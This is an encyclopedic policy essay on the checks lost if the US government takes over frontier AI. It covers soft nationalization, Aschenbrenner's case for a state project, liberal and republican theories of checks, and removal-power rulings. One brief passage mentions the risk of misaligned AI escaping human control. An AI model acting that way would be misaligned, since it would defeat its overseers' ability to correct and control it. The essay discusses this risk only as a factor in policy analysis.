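# Checks lost when frontier AI moves from competing firms to the state

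## State control of frontier AI and the case for it

Private companies build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Writers with quite different politics have argued that the United States government should take over this work, or will eventually have to, because no private person should hold decisive military power. Critics answer that a takeover would give the executive branch both military power and AI power, and would remove the checks that rival firms, employees, investors and the press now provide. A check is anything that can stop, delay, expose or penalize a misuse of power.

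In late 2026 a handful of American companies lead frontier AI. The six that signed a White House accord in September are a fair list of them. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the six are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude), Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and Nvidia, whose main business is AI chips. These companies are private in that the state does not own them, though several are publicly traded. China has its own developers. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 survey in The Cairo Review, reports that the Chinese state mostly steers private firms through registration rules, procurement and the allocation of computing power, and has little need to seize them.

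The case for a takeover depends on the idea of a decisive capability, meaning AI strong enough to let its holder overpower rivals at home or abroad. Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his essay *Situational Awareness* that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than humans, would give "a decisive economic and military advantage". He had in mind superhuman hacking, new biological weapons, and drone swarms stealthy enough to destroy a country's nuclear deterrent in a first strike. He expected the existing American arsenal to be obsolete by the early 2030s, and thought a lead of a few months might decide a war.

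As of December 2026, no developer is known to have an AI capability that would let it overpower a state. The closest known capability, which is serious but still far short of that, is in computer security. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and at first gave it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review cites reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the military's signals-intelligence agency, has used Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

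### The degrees of state control

A government can gain a great deal of control over a company without buying it. The table lists the main ways in rough order of how much the government takes over.

| Degree | What the government gains | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duties | Information about models, safety tests and computing clusters | Biden imposed a federal duty in 2023; Trump revoked the order in 2025 |
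| Early access | Use of a model before its release | Voluntary, under an order of June 2026 |
| Conditions on release | A say in who may use a model, and when | No licensing power; one temporary restriction in mid-2026 |
| Equity stakes | Part ownership, with whatever votes come with the shares | Under discussion since June 2026 |
| Directed contracts | Work and computing capacity on the government's terms | Defense and intelligence agencies buy models by contract |
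| Forced merger | One national project in place of rival firms | None |
| Ownership | Full title and final command | None |

The order is rough because a small shareholding may give the state less influence than a contract on which a company depends. Soft nationalization is the usual name for control that the state gains through orders, access rules, stakes or contracts while the developers stay in private hands. Nationalization proper begins when the state takes ownership or final command. Final command alone is enough, so a forced merger under government direction would count even if every shareholder kept their shares.

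### What the US government has done so far

The federal government took the first of these steps and then reversed it. In 2023 President Biden issued an order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defense, to make developers of powerful models share safety-test results and details of their large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as the legal news service Mondaq notes. New York and California, by contrast, have adopted a series of laws on frontier models, according to the law firm Pillsbury. The firm also points to a bipartisan draft in Congress that would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

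Early access to models has gone much further. NIST (2026), the federal standards institute, announced on 5 May that it had expanded its agreements with developers to test their models, in classified settings where necessary. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic, which already had such agreements. Developers often hand over versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators from across the government can see capabilities the safeguards would otherwise block.

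A month later, on 2 June, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests of how capable a model is in cyber operations, and a voluntary arrangement with developers. The director of the NSA uses the test results to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Under the voluntary arrangement, a company can ask whether a model it is developing is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", and choose those partners with the government. Because the tests measure only cyber capability, a model would not be covered for being dangerous in another field, such as biology. The order states that it authorizes no mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

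It is unclear how free companies are to decline. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the order voluntary in form, but described its classified benchmarks and government-managed review window as significant new institutional machinery. Several AI executives reportedly believe that officials now expect early access and constant consultation around major launches. The Cairo Review thinks this begins to resemble an informal review before release.

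Outsiders can check very little of this. In August The Next Web reported that the White House had finished the framework on time and would not publish it, though it is not classified. The threshold for coverage is classified, and officials share it with developers only "as appropriate". Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the White House meeting had agreed to the arrangement, but that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed it. It added that the public and much of the industry still did not know who the trusted partners were. A smaller developer might not know whether the rules apply to it.

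Direct control over release is less established. The government restricted access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model for a time in mid-2026, but it had no settled procedure for making that decision.

The newest measures, from the autumn, created commitments and offices but did not change ownership. On 29 September the White House published the accord that the six companies had signed. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of it voluntary according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies over regulating them, according to Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. The term "super intelligence" comes from an order issued the same day, which adopts it in place of "artificial intelligence" for government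 use, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of three administration officials, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, names Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as the other members.

### Talk of government stakes

Serious public discussion of ownership began in June. On June 5, Trump told reporters that the government might take equity stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compared his remarks with a similar idea that Senator Bernie Sanders had put forward days before. Under one version, OpenAI would donate shares to a "Public Wealth Fund". Tech Times' *Trump Says The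 US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) reported that Sanders wanted to go further and that Anthropic was staying out.

In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted each leading AI company to give five percent of its equity to US sovereign funds, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may be willing to give away shares as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own struggle to make a profit. If he is right, a stake could tie the government to a company's success as much as it tied the company to the government.

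By 1 November the stakes were still a proposal. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026), writing for a magazine hostile to government intervention, objected that the stakes would concentrate still more power in Washington. The idea has a precedent, since the government already owns part of the chipmaker Intel. Nobody has settled the terms, which would determine how much control the government gets with five percent of an AI company. The most important is whether the shares carry votes or a seat on the board.

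Nothing above this level has happened. A draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn mentions "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" in connection with artificial superintelligence, and The Cairo Review reads the phrase as an early sign of contingency planning. Its overall judgment is that the United States is not close to formal nationalization while soft nationalization is already under way. A direct takeover would raise questions of compensation, liability, antitrust and constitutional law that no one could resolve quickly. The survey therefore expects something like the defense industry: private ownership, heavy dependence on the state, security clearances, and government priority in a crisis. It names four developments that could push matters further:

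- a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold
- a major advance that officials learn of too late
- armed forces that come to rely on frontier models
- a Chinese breakthrough or a comparable shock from abroad

### The chain-of-command argument

Aschenbrenner expected much more than this. In "IV. The Project", the chapter on government in *Situational Awareness*, he forecast a state-led effort to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He presents this primarily as a prediction, but he also argues that it is the only sane choice among bad options. Any defender of private development has to answer his reasons.

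The argument starts from the widely accepted principle that in a democracy the elected government controls the military. Superintelligence will, at least at first, be the most powerful weapon there is, so neither a chief executive nor a nonprofit board should command it, just as Elon Musk should not command the country's nuclear missiles. On this view, the radical proposal is to leave such power with companies and trust their executives to be benevolent. Aschenbrenner thinks it plausible that the head of a private lab could overthrow the US government. Employees could not prevent this by refusing to help, because AI would by then be doing most of their work.

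Aschenbrenner also argues that the labs have an "utter lack of internal controls". He says an unvetted employee could go rogue without anyone noticing. Foreign spies could steal a finished model, and he doubts that any company could withstand a determined Chinese effort without help from the intelligence agencies. He does not trust special governance arrangements, which he says "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman and had to take him back within days. This part of the case rests on how the companies behaved up to 2024, so better controls could weaken it. The September accord covers internal controls and board oversight, but it is voluntary, and Aschenbrenner does not rely on voluntary promises. He adds that commercial rivals will find it hard to slow down together even when they all see the danger.

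The case rests mainly on a claim about institutions. Aschenbrenner calls it Burkean, after Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century statesman who trusted long-established institutions over newly designed ones. The American military has long had the means to seize power or kill nearly everyone in the country. It has done neither, and he credits the constitution, the courts, the separation of powers and shared norms, including the norm that generals refuse illegal orders. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach quotes him as saying that American checks and balances have held for over 200 years. Nobody keeps the government's nuclear weapons in check by letting many private companies own arsenals too. If that is the right comparison, having several rival AI companies is no safeguard, and the sensible course is to put AI under the only chain of command that has proved itself with earlier weapons.

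Aschenbrenner says that state control need not mean literal nationalization. The labs might merge more or less "voluntarily", perhaps through defense contracts or a joint venture with the cloud companies, and deal with the Pentagon much as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site. Private companies would be free to pursue civilian uses once the danger had passed, as happened with nuclear power and jet aircraft. Dubach still calls this arrangement the largest peacetime industrial nationalization in American history, and that description is more accurate if the test is who has final command.

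Aschenbrenner concedes in a footnote to Situational Awareness that the nuclear comparison is weaker in one respect. Companies help make parts for nuclear weapons, but the government never lets them possess an assembled one. The merged AI project would leave far more in private hands. So even under his plan, the record of nuclear command does not carry over directly, and somebody would have to design rules for a new kind of institution.

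### A call for confiscation from the left

Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, reached a similar conclusion in the autumn of 2026, though his politics are nearly the opposite. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) describes AI as a weapon of mass destruction that a few oligarchs control. His evidence comes largely from the industry. An Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above ten percent, and another employee resigned because, he said, the companies were gambling with people's lives. The public cannot see inside the labs, so it cannot tell whether they are building an extinction machine or committing fraud. Ackerman also attacks a bill that Anthropic has been promoting in Congress, which would let regulators block a model that threatened more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. He reads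 this as permission to kill up to 50 people. That reading is polemical, since a threshold for blocking a product does not make smaller harms lawful, but the bill does show how much the companies now help decide what risk is acceptable.

Ackerman (2026) wrote *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* to correct some readers who took his earlier column for a bailout proposal. He says that the owners should get nothing, calls the matter "a sovereignty question" that the people must win, and proposes using the Defense Production Act to take control. The legal path is doubtful, because the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and so far the government has used the Act on AI developers only to make them file reports. But Ackerman's moral claim does not depend on whether the owners are paid. He holds that if a technology can end lives on a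 vast scale and remove millions of jobs, the public should own it.

Aschenbrenner wants a defense project that can beat China, while Ackerman wants to take the AI industry away from its owners. Ackerman also complains that the companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but the government that would confiscate them already runs it. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this problem more openly. He suggests requiring Senate confirmation for key officials, notes that most of Congress and the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, and hopes that democratic allies would provide another check. He leaves open how the checks and balances would work, and admits that hardly anyone has tried to find out.

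His own forecast gives a reason to doubt the institutions he trusts. They have worked partly because governments needed people to carry out their orders, and some of those people could refuse. If AI can make a company's employees unnecessary to a coup, it can do the same for soldiers and officials. A state takeover would address the objection to an executive having a private arsenal, but not the question of what would restrain the government.

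## The argument that separate private owners restrain the government

The main argument against a takeover starts from the question Aschenbrenner leaves open, of what would restrain the government. Different writers stress different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. A takeover would put military power and AI power under one command, that of the executive branch.
2. At present, rival companies, employees, investors and the press restrain the misuse of AI.
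3. A takeover would remove these restraints or weaken them.
4. Congress, the courts and other public checks would not make up for the loss in time.

A state takeover of frontier AI therefore raises the risk of misuse. Having several developers of comparable strength, separately owned and independent of the state, is a safeguard against that misuse.

### What would have to be true

Joining the two powers matters only if final command passes to the president and to officials he can dismiss. Congress could in principle give a national project to an independent board with fixed terms, which would make the argument much weaker. The government would also have to gain something it cannot get by contract. Defense and intelligence agencies already buy frontier models, but they do not yet direct the developers' research and cannot keep the best model for themselves.

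The claim that private parties restrain misuse rests on three mechanisms, which are refusal, detection and counterweight. Refusal means that a developer or employee declines to supply a capability or carry out a task. It works only if the government cannot get the same thing elsewhere, so having many developers can weaken it. Detection means that someone outside a project who has the skill to understand it discovers a misuse and exposes it. Having more developers makes this easier, since one alert outsider may be enough. A rival acts as a counterweight when it uses comparable capability to resist or defend, which requires it to be close behind the leader and willing to act on other people's behalf.

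A takeover removes these restraints only if they depend on private ownership. Some clearly do, since investors cannot sell shares they no longer own, and a researcher who leaves the only frontier project has no rival to join. Others would partly survive, because civil servants can also resign, leak or refuse an unlawful order. The effect depends largely on how much control the government gains. A five percent stake without votes leaves every company able to refuse government demands, whereas a forced merger puts a single developer under government command.

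Congress can pass oversight laws and courts can stop an unlawful program, so supporters of the argument have to show that these bodies would act too slowly, or learn too little, while the capability was growing. This is their sharpest disagreement with Aschenbrenner, who expects the Constitution and the courts to keep restraining the government.

Even if all four premises are true, they show only that a takeover would make misuse by the government more likely. Companies can misuse AI too, and foreign spies can steal it from them. To conclude that a takeover raises the overall risk, supporters of the argument must also assume that the dangers it removes are smaller than the ones it creates, and they tend to leave that assumption unstated.

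### Madison, Hayek and Friedman

The idea that rival interests can restrain power is at least as old as the American constitution. In *The Federalist 51* (1788), James Madison argued that external limits on the branches of government were inadequate. Each branch needed the legal means to resist the others, and its officials needed a personal motive to use them. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. Madison considered voters the primary control on government, but he thought experience had shown the need for "auxiliary precautions."

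Madison was designing public offices, so anyone who applies his idea to companies is extending it. He gives some support for this when he says that people use rival interests to make up for poor motives in all human affairs, "private as well as public". But he also wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others, and to depend on them as little as possible for their pay. Judges who relied on the legislature for their salaries would be independent in name only, and so would an AI developer that earned most of its revenue from the Pentagon. AI developers also have no constitutional office to defend. They resist the government with ordinary property and contract rights, and their main motive is profit, so they will sometimes have reason to give the government what it wants.

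The Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek applied the idea to ownership. In a passage from *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that the Foundation for Economic Education (2015) reprints, he argues that individuals can decide what to do with their lives only because many independent owners share control of the means of production. He repeats a line from Leon Trotsky's attack on Stalin's Soviet Union, that where the state is the sole employer, "opposition means death by slow starvation".

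A national AI project would not have quite that much power over anyone. A researcher who quit in protest could still earn a living elsewhere, but could not keep working at the frontier and would have no rival project to take their knowledge to. Hayek's point therefore still applies, but only to the government's power over a small group of specialists. He also admitted that private wealth can be used to coerce people, but held that it never amounts to control over a person's whole life. That was a reasonable claim about a steel company, but it is much less obvious for a company that owned a superintelligence.

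The economist Milton Friedman came closest to the present argument. In the first chapter of *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), he suggests that the total amount of political power is roughly fixed, so a central government that gains power usually takes it from local ones. Economic power is easier to spread, since a country can have many millionaires but hardly more than one outstanding leader. In separate hands, economic power can offset political power, but "if economic power is joined to political power, concentration seems almost inevitable". In an essay also titled "Capitalism and Freedom", Friedman describes the market as "part of a broader system of checks and balances".

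Friedman's best evidence concerns jobs. He says government employees who came under suspicion in the McCarthy era could risk refusing to answer questions because private employers might still hire them. His other case is Hollywood, where the studios blacklisted about 150 writers from 1947. By early 1959, blacklisted people were reportedly writing at least 15 percent of current films because producers wanted good scripts. But the example also counts against his argument, because the studios were private competitors and imposed the blacklist together, which Friedman himself calls collusion. Competition did weaken the blacklist, but that took about a decade, which would be far too slow to stop a seizure of power.

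Friedman thought capitalism was necessary for political freedom but not sufficient, since Fascist Italy and tsarist Russia had private enterprise without being free. He considered monopoly a serious problem because it leaves people without alternatives, and there are far fewer frontier AI developers than the many millionaires in his argument. He also made an exception for national defense, which he left to political decision because citizens of the same country cannot have different amounts of it. A decisive military capability falls within that exception, so his book alone does not make a case for leaving one in private hands.

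*Ideology and Utopia in Milton Friedman*, published in the left-wing magazine *Dissent*, is harsher. It dismisses Friedman's link between markets and political freedom as too imprecise to prove or disprove, and as unsupported by history in any case. This criticism may well be right about the general theory, but the argument about AI needs only the narrower claim that these particular companies restrain this particular government, which can be tested against evidence.

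### Two neighboring ideas

The separation of powers divides the government among the president, Congress and the courts. A government takeover of AI would leave that division formally intact, because Congress could still hold hearings and judges could still issue orders. Separate private owners add restraints from outside the government, but these still depend on the restraints inside it, since a company that refuses a president's demand may need a court to protect it from retaliation.

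Antitrust law protects competition in markets. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* expresses the usual concern that the companies that shaped the online platforms are using the same resources to dominate AI, at the expense of innovation. Someone worried about government misuse would often want the same thing as an antitrust lawyer, such as blocking a merger between two leading developers, but they would disagree about some agreements between rivals. If every developer agreed never to build tools for mass domestic surveillance, the antitrust lawyer might see an illegal boycott, while the person worried about government misuse would welcome the agreement. One possible solution, raised in The Cognitive Revolution's mid-2026 podcast interview *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, is for the Federal Trade Commission to announce in advance that it would not treat a narrow agreement to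 slow down as a cartel.

Competition also does not guarantee independence. Five rivals that all depended on defense contracts might satisfy an antitrust authority and still do little to restrain the government. Hard Reset's *The Fusing of AI Firms and the State* argues that the administration and the big technology companies are already consolidating the industry together. Part of its evidence is that officials deleted government blog posts that supported open-source AI and consumer protection. The deletions are weak evidence of this, but the worry is fair, because companies that share the government's interests have little reason to expose or refuse it.

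### Who applies the argument to AI

Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, makes this argument most directly in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He opposes both government ownership and softer arrangements, and thinks a decentralized industry guards against concentrated power because people can choose among models and sources of knowledge. He quotes Greg Lukianoff, who heads a free-speech organization, warning that a government monopoly on advanced AI could "dominate and distort the production of knowledge". The essay is mostly about innovation, cronyism and speech, and barely discusses military force.

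Thierer is more useful on how officials can use a partial stake to apply political pressure. He writes for the R Street Institute that the Trump administration took equity stakes or "golden shares", which carry special rights, in a dozen companies within a year. It then used its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Officials could put the same kind of pressure on an AI company. Thierer also cites the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airline routes and fares. President Carter appointed the economist Alfred Kahn to help fix the board, but Kahn found it so protective of existing airlines that he worked to abolish it. If state control of AI worked the same way, it would protect the current leaders and discourage new rivals, even without a forced merger.

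Dean Ball, the guest in the podcast interview, was the main staff author of the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan. He has since joined OpenAI and so has an interest in the outcome. He wrote *Clawed*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, in March 2026, when the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing to lift its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Ball concedes that the military probably should not accept policy conditions from a supplier, that companies probably should not try to set them, and that canceling the contract would have been a rational response. He condemns the threat to ruin the company, which he regards as an attack on private property because the owner could neither set terms nor walk away. He also warns against equating democratic control with governmental control. His essay therefore supports a company's right to leave a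 deal, which is a much narrower right than directing the military while staying in one.

In the Cognitive Revolution interview, Ball went further, saying that government monopolization of frontier AI could lead to "very scary outcomes from a civil liberties perspective", whoever was president. Part of his concern is that a closed circle of perhaps twenty officials, most with little background in AI, would be worse at working out how to handle the technology than a society of many people doing so in parallel.

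The host, Nathan Labenz, asked what would stop the government from taking the models. Ball acknowledged that the state holds the monopoly on legitimate violence and could use the Defense Production Act to claim computing capacity ahead of other customers. But he argued that the government and the companies depend on each other. He said one intelligence agency collects so much data in a year that reviewing it would take eight million analysts, and that AI has cut the number of people involved in targeting a missile from 2,000 to 20. Chief executives can also warn officials that their best researchers would rebel. Labenz replied that automated research would make that threat much weaker. Ball's targeting figure also suggests that automation weakens this kind of check, since the 1,980 people no longer involved can no longer object.

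Ball puts more faith in widespread use of frontier AI. He argues that if banks, universities and every major industry depend on frontier models, they will all have reason to resist a seizure. He describes this as Madisonian, "ambition checking ambition", and thinks it would be much harder to achieve if only the government, the developers and a few favored firms could use the best models. By this argument, the number of organizations that use frontier AI may matter more than the number that build it. A single developer with a million dependent customers would have many allies against a seizure, even though frontier AI would not have several private owners.

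Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, has spent years calling for more public oversight of AI. In *Are Anthropic and its supporters hypocritical, naive, and anti-democratic?* (2026), he defends on democratic grounds a company's right to refuse government demands. He agrees that voters should choose their leaders and that those leaders should decide national security policy, but argues that this does not oblige private parties to supply whatever the state demands, on the state's terms, under threat of destruction. A far-sighted defense secretary might even welcome contractual limits as protection against a less scrupulous successor. Wiblin also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support companies' restrictions on military use as to say the military should use AI tools however it wants. The poll suggests that the public does not see such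 limits as an affront to democracy, though it cannot settle who has the authority to set them. All of these points would apply equally to a sole supplier, so Wiblin leaves open whether several developers are safer than one.

Supporters also need an answer to Aschenbrenner's point about China. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026) offers one. It argues that the United States can beat China at the frontier but not at centralization, and that an authoritarian government cannot copy plurality without losing control. But China already has several AI developers, so the plurality its government cannot copy must depend on developers being independent of the state. American companies would have to be independent in the same way for the argument to hold.

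### The objection that private power also dominates

Hayek and Friedman both thought the gravest coercion comes from the state. Philip Pettit, an Irish political philosopher, gives a reason to fear private power as well. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as the absence of domination. A person is unfree if someone else can interfere in their choices at will, even if they never do. Pettit's standard example is a slave with a kind master. By this measure a chief executive with a decisive capability would dominate everybody else, however well he behaved.

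The American philosopher Elizabeth Anderson makes a related case about work in *Private Government* (2017). Employers give orders and back them with penalties, which she counts as a kind of government. She calls it private because the people under it have no say in it and no right to an explanation. She does not think the freedom to quit solves the problem, and compares that view to saying that Mussolini was no dictator because Italians could emigrate. Her argument challenges Friedman's claim that other employers protect the employee.

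Some writers on AI share the concern. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), security technologist Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders hope that public ownership could align the models with democratic values instead of corporate profits. In Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan*, they call the concentration of power among tech oligarchs the most urgent risk from AI, but reject Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for the government to take half of the companies' stock. Even Ball, in an interview with Wiblin, worried about dangerous "power imbalances" if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion.

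These objections refute the view that AI is safe as long as the state keeps out. They also account for the harm that private owners might do, which the four premises omit. But they do not show that a state takeover would end domination. Pettit treats domination by the state as a separate danger, and wants tight constraints on any state strong enough to prevent private domination. Moving a decisive capability from a chief executive to a president changes who dominates, and it helps the public only if the president is under tighter control. Similarly, a classified project that voters could not inspect would be private government in Anderson's sense, even if the state owned all of it.

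Anderson's point about quitting does little to weaken the argument about AI, which relies on quitting for a different reason. Friedman wanted alternative jobs to make workers free. The AI argument depends on whether departing researchers deprive a leader of skills he needs, and they can do that without being free in Anderson's sense.

Pettit's work does reveal a weakness in relying on separate owners for protection. He discusses two ways to prevent domination. One is to give the parties roughly equal power so that each can defend itself, and the other is to set up a constitutional authority over them all. Rival developers may have roughly equal power among themselves, but ordinary citizens have no AI company of their own and are protected only if some company chooses to protect them.

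### The objection that the state must hold the monopoly on force

Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, and Noah Smith, an economist, responded to the Anthropic dispute by defending the state's claim to control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had likened selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Thompson reasons that if AI is comparable to nuclear weapons, a developer that insists on the final say over its models is building a power base that could rival the US military. He argues that no government will tolerate this, so the company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its leader.

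Thompson also endorses a democratic argument from Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, though Thompson's own case does not depend on it. Even a seemingly simple ban on autonomous weapons requires someone to decide what counts as autonomous, and Luckey thinks elected leaders should decide.

In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, Smith argues that having several private owners is no safeguard. Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs or tanks with working main guns, because a state that a private force can defeat can no longer make laws or protect anyone. Smith writes that if one company controlled a superintelligence, its head would be emperor of the earth. If several companies did, the world would have a small set of "warlords", elected governments would be just as powerless, and citizens would still have no control over their rulers.

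This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that rival companies will act as counterweights. A company able to resist the armed forces on the public's behalf could also resist them on its own behalf, and the public would have no vote on which it did. Refusing to supply the state and detecting what it does don't require that ability. A monopoly on force means that nobody else may use force without the state's permission. It doesn't require every supplier to sell or outsiders to remain ignorant, and it doesn't settle which officials should hold the force. Madison wanted to keep power in public hands but divide it, first between the federal and state governments and then among the branches of each.

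However, the difference between refusing and holding a private arsenal shrinks as AI gets stronger. A company that declines to hand over a model, unlike one that declines to build a missile, still has what it refused to supply. If that model were a decisive capability, the refusal would leave a private person better armed than the state. Thompson himself says current models are obviously not that powerful, so for now his objection is a forecast. If the forecast came true, supporters of plurality would need an arrangement in which no single company could use such a capability alone. Thierer does not describe one, and Ball, who wants developers to counterbalance the government, admits that he does not know exactly how to strike the balance.

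Neither critic calls for a single state project. Smith wants the government to regulate AI as it regulates weapons, and private companies make most American weapons. Thompson wants new laws on surveillance and stronger oversight. He also supports open-source models because he argues that once AI has spread, "the best defense against AI will be AI". He would prefer the government to hold the power only if the alternative were a few private owners of closed systems.

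Wiblin replies that Thompson slides from predicting what powerful states do to telling people to accept it. He also doubts that fear of a private superweapon explains the Pentagon's conduct, since a government with that fear would have acted against the whole industry instead of one company. Both replies are fair, but the prediction matters even if it doesn't justify what states do. If a government will ruin any company whose refusal seriously harms it, companies can safely refuse only the things it can do without. They can refuse anything more important only while courts, voters or their own usefulness deter the government from retaliating.

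## How a takeover would join military and AI power in the executive

The president already commands the armed forces, and a takeover would put frontier AI under him as well. How much power this would add depends on what one national project could do that several companies cannot, and on how many people's obedience the president would still need.

### Merging several projects into one

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared the two arrangements in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they describe as a rough research note. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can. They expect a merger of all Western AGI development to concentrate power in three ways.

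The merged project would have no Western competitors. It would hold resources now split among rivals, above all computing power. Fewer outsiders would have both the skill to recognize malpractice and a reason to expose it. The project would also no longer have to win customers by showing that its systems serve them rather than their developer.

Everyone else would also have worse AI. Companies that compete for customers want to sell better models sooner, to more people, at lower prices, and a monopoly has much less reason to. Hadshar and Davidson are thinking mainly of future systems that could give people far more control over their lives, rather than chatbots. The loss would also matter in politics, because a congressional committee or a newspaper with AI nearly as good as the president's might work out what he was doing in time to respond.

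Finally, the project and the government would become less independent of each other. Officials will work with frontier developers however many there are, but their attention is limited, and "there's only one President". If there were only one project, they could involve themselves in much more of its work, and it would gain access to the government's other resources.

Only this closer integration joins military and AI power directly. The other two effects increase how much AI power the president would acquire. The argument from limited attention is fairly weak with the current number of developers, since the government already has testing agreements with five and seems able to deal with all of them. The president's command over a national project is a stronger reason to expect integration. He can threaten a contractor who declines an assignment, but he can simply replace the project's director.

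A takeover would add less to the concentration of power if one company were going to dominate anyway. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that this is inevitable. Rising costs will reduce the number of developers, but if AGI earned more than twice what it cost to train, two projects could split the revenue and both cover their costs. The government could also limit a leader's advantage, for example by making it sell rivals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of systems trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

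Good design could also reduce the concentration of power. A national project might let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, and Congress might bar it from lobbying or investing in the media. The two researchers expect such rules to be less reliable than real competition. A company with rivals has to sell its best models to survive, but a national project would share its best models only as a matter of policy, which its leaders could change.

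They find it "very unclear" whether centralizing would be good or bad. Their best guess, held with little confidence, is that it would be bad on balance because it would concentrate power. In favor of centralizing, a single project would end the race among Western companies and be harder for spies to steal from. But they expect China to respond by speeding up and trying harder to steal the technology, which would cancel much of the benefit. They admit they could be wrong about this, for instance if China lacked the chips to speed up, or if the government could secure one project properly but not several.

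Much also depends on how likely AI is to escape human control. Hadshar and Davidson put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10 percent, lower than many others do. Someone who thought the risk was several times higher could accept everything they say about concentrated power and still prefer a single project that could slow down.

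### The president's legal control

A project inside the Defense Department would come under the president's command without any new legal doctrine, because the Constitution makes him commander in chief and the secretary of defense serves at his pleasure. Courts would probably not interfere much. *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) notes that judges usually defer to presidents on military matters and treat many national security decisions as political questions outside their role. Exceptions include the 1952 ruling that stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills without authority from Congress. That ruling would help a company resist a takeover Congress had not approved, but it would do little to restrain a project Congress had created.

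Congress might try instead to put the project under an independent board whose members the president could dismiss only for misconduct. It used this design for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer law. In March 2025 Trump fired the commission's two Democrats, including Rebecca Slaughter, without alleging any of the grounds the law required. She sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement based on *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 precedent that had protected commissioners like her.

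On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one person, and everyone else who uses it does so on his behalf. On this reasoning, voters can hold the president responsible for his subordinates only if he can remove them. The Court therefore struck down the commissioners' protection from removal and overruled what was left of the 1935 precedent.

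The Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter* makes an independent AI board much harder to create. Congress can probably no longer protect the members of any commission that wields executive power from being removed without cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). An agency wields that power when it enforces a mandate from Congress against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules or suing in the government's name. A board that took over companies or licensed models would clearly wield it. A board that only ran a laboratory might argue that it did not, because the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, but that argument would be hard to win if the laboratory were building weapons for the commander in chief.

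In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court preserved the Federal Reserve's independence. It upheld the governors' protection from removal because of the central bank's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI board would lack. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule, and supporters of an AI board would have to raise the same objection.

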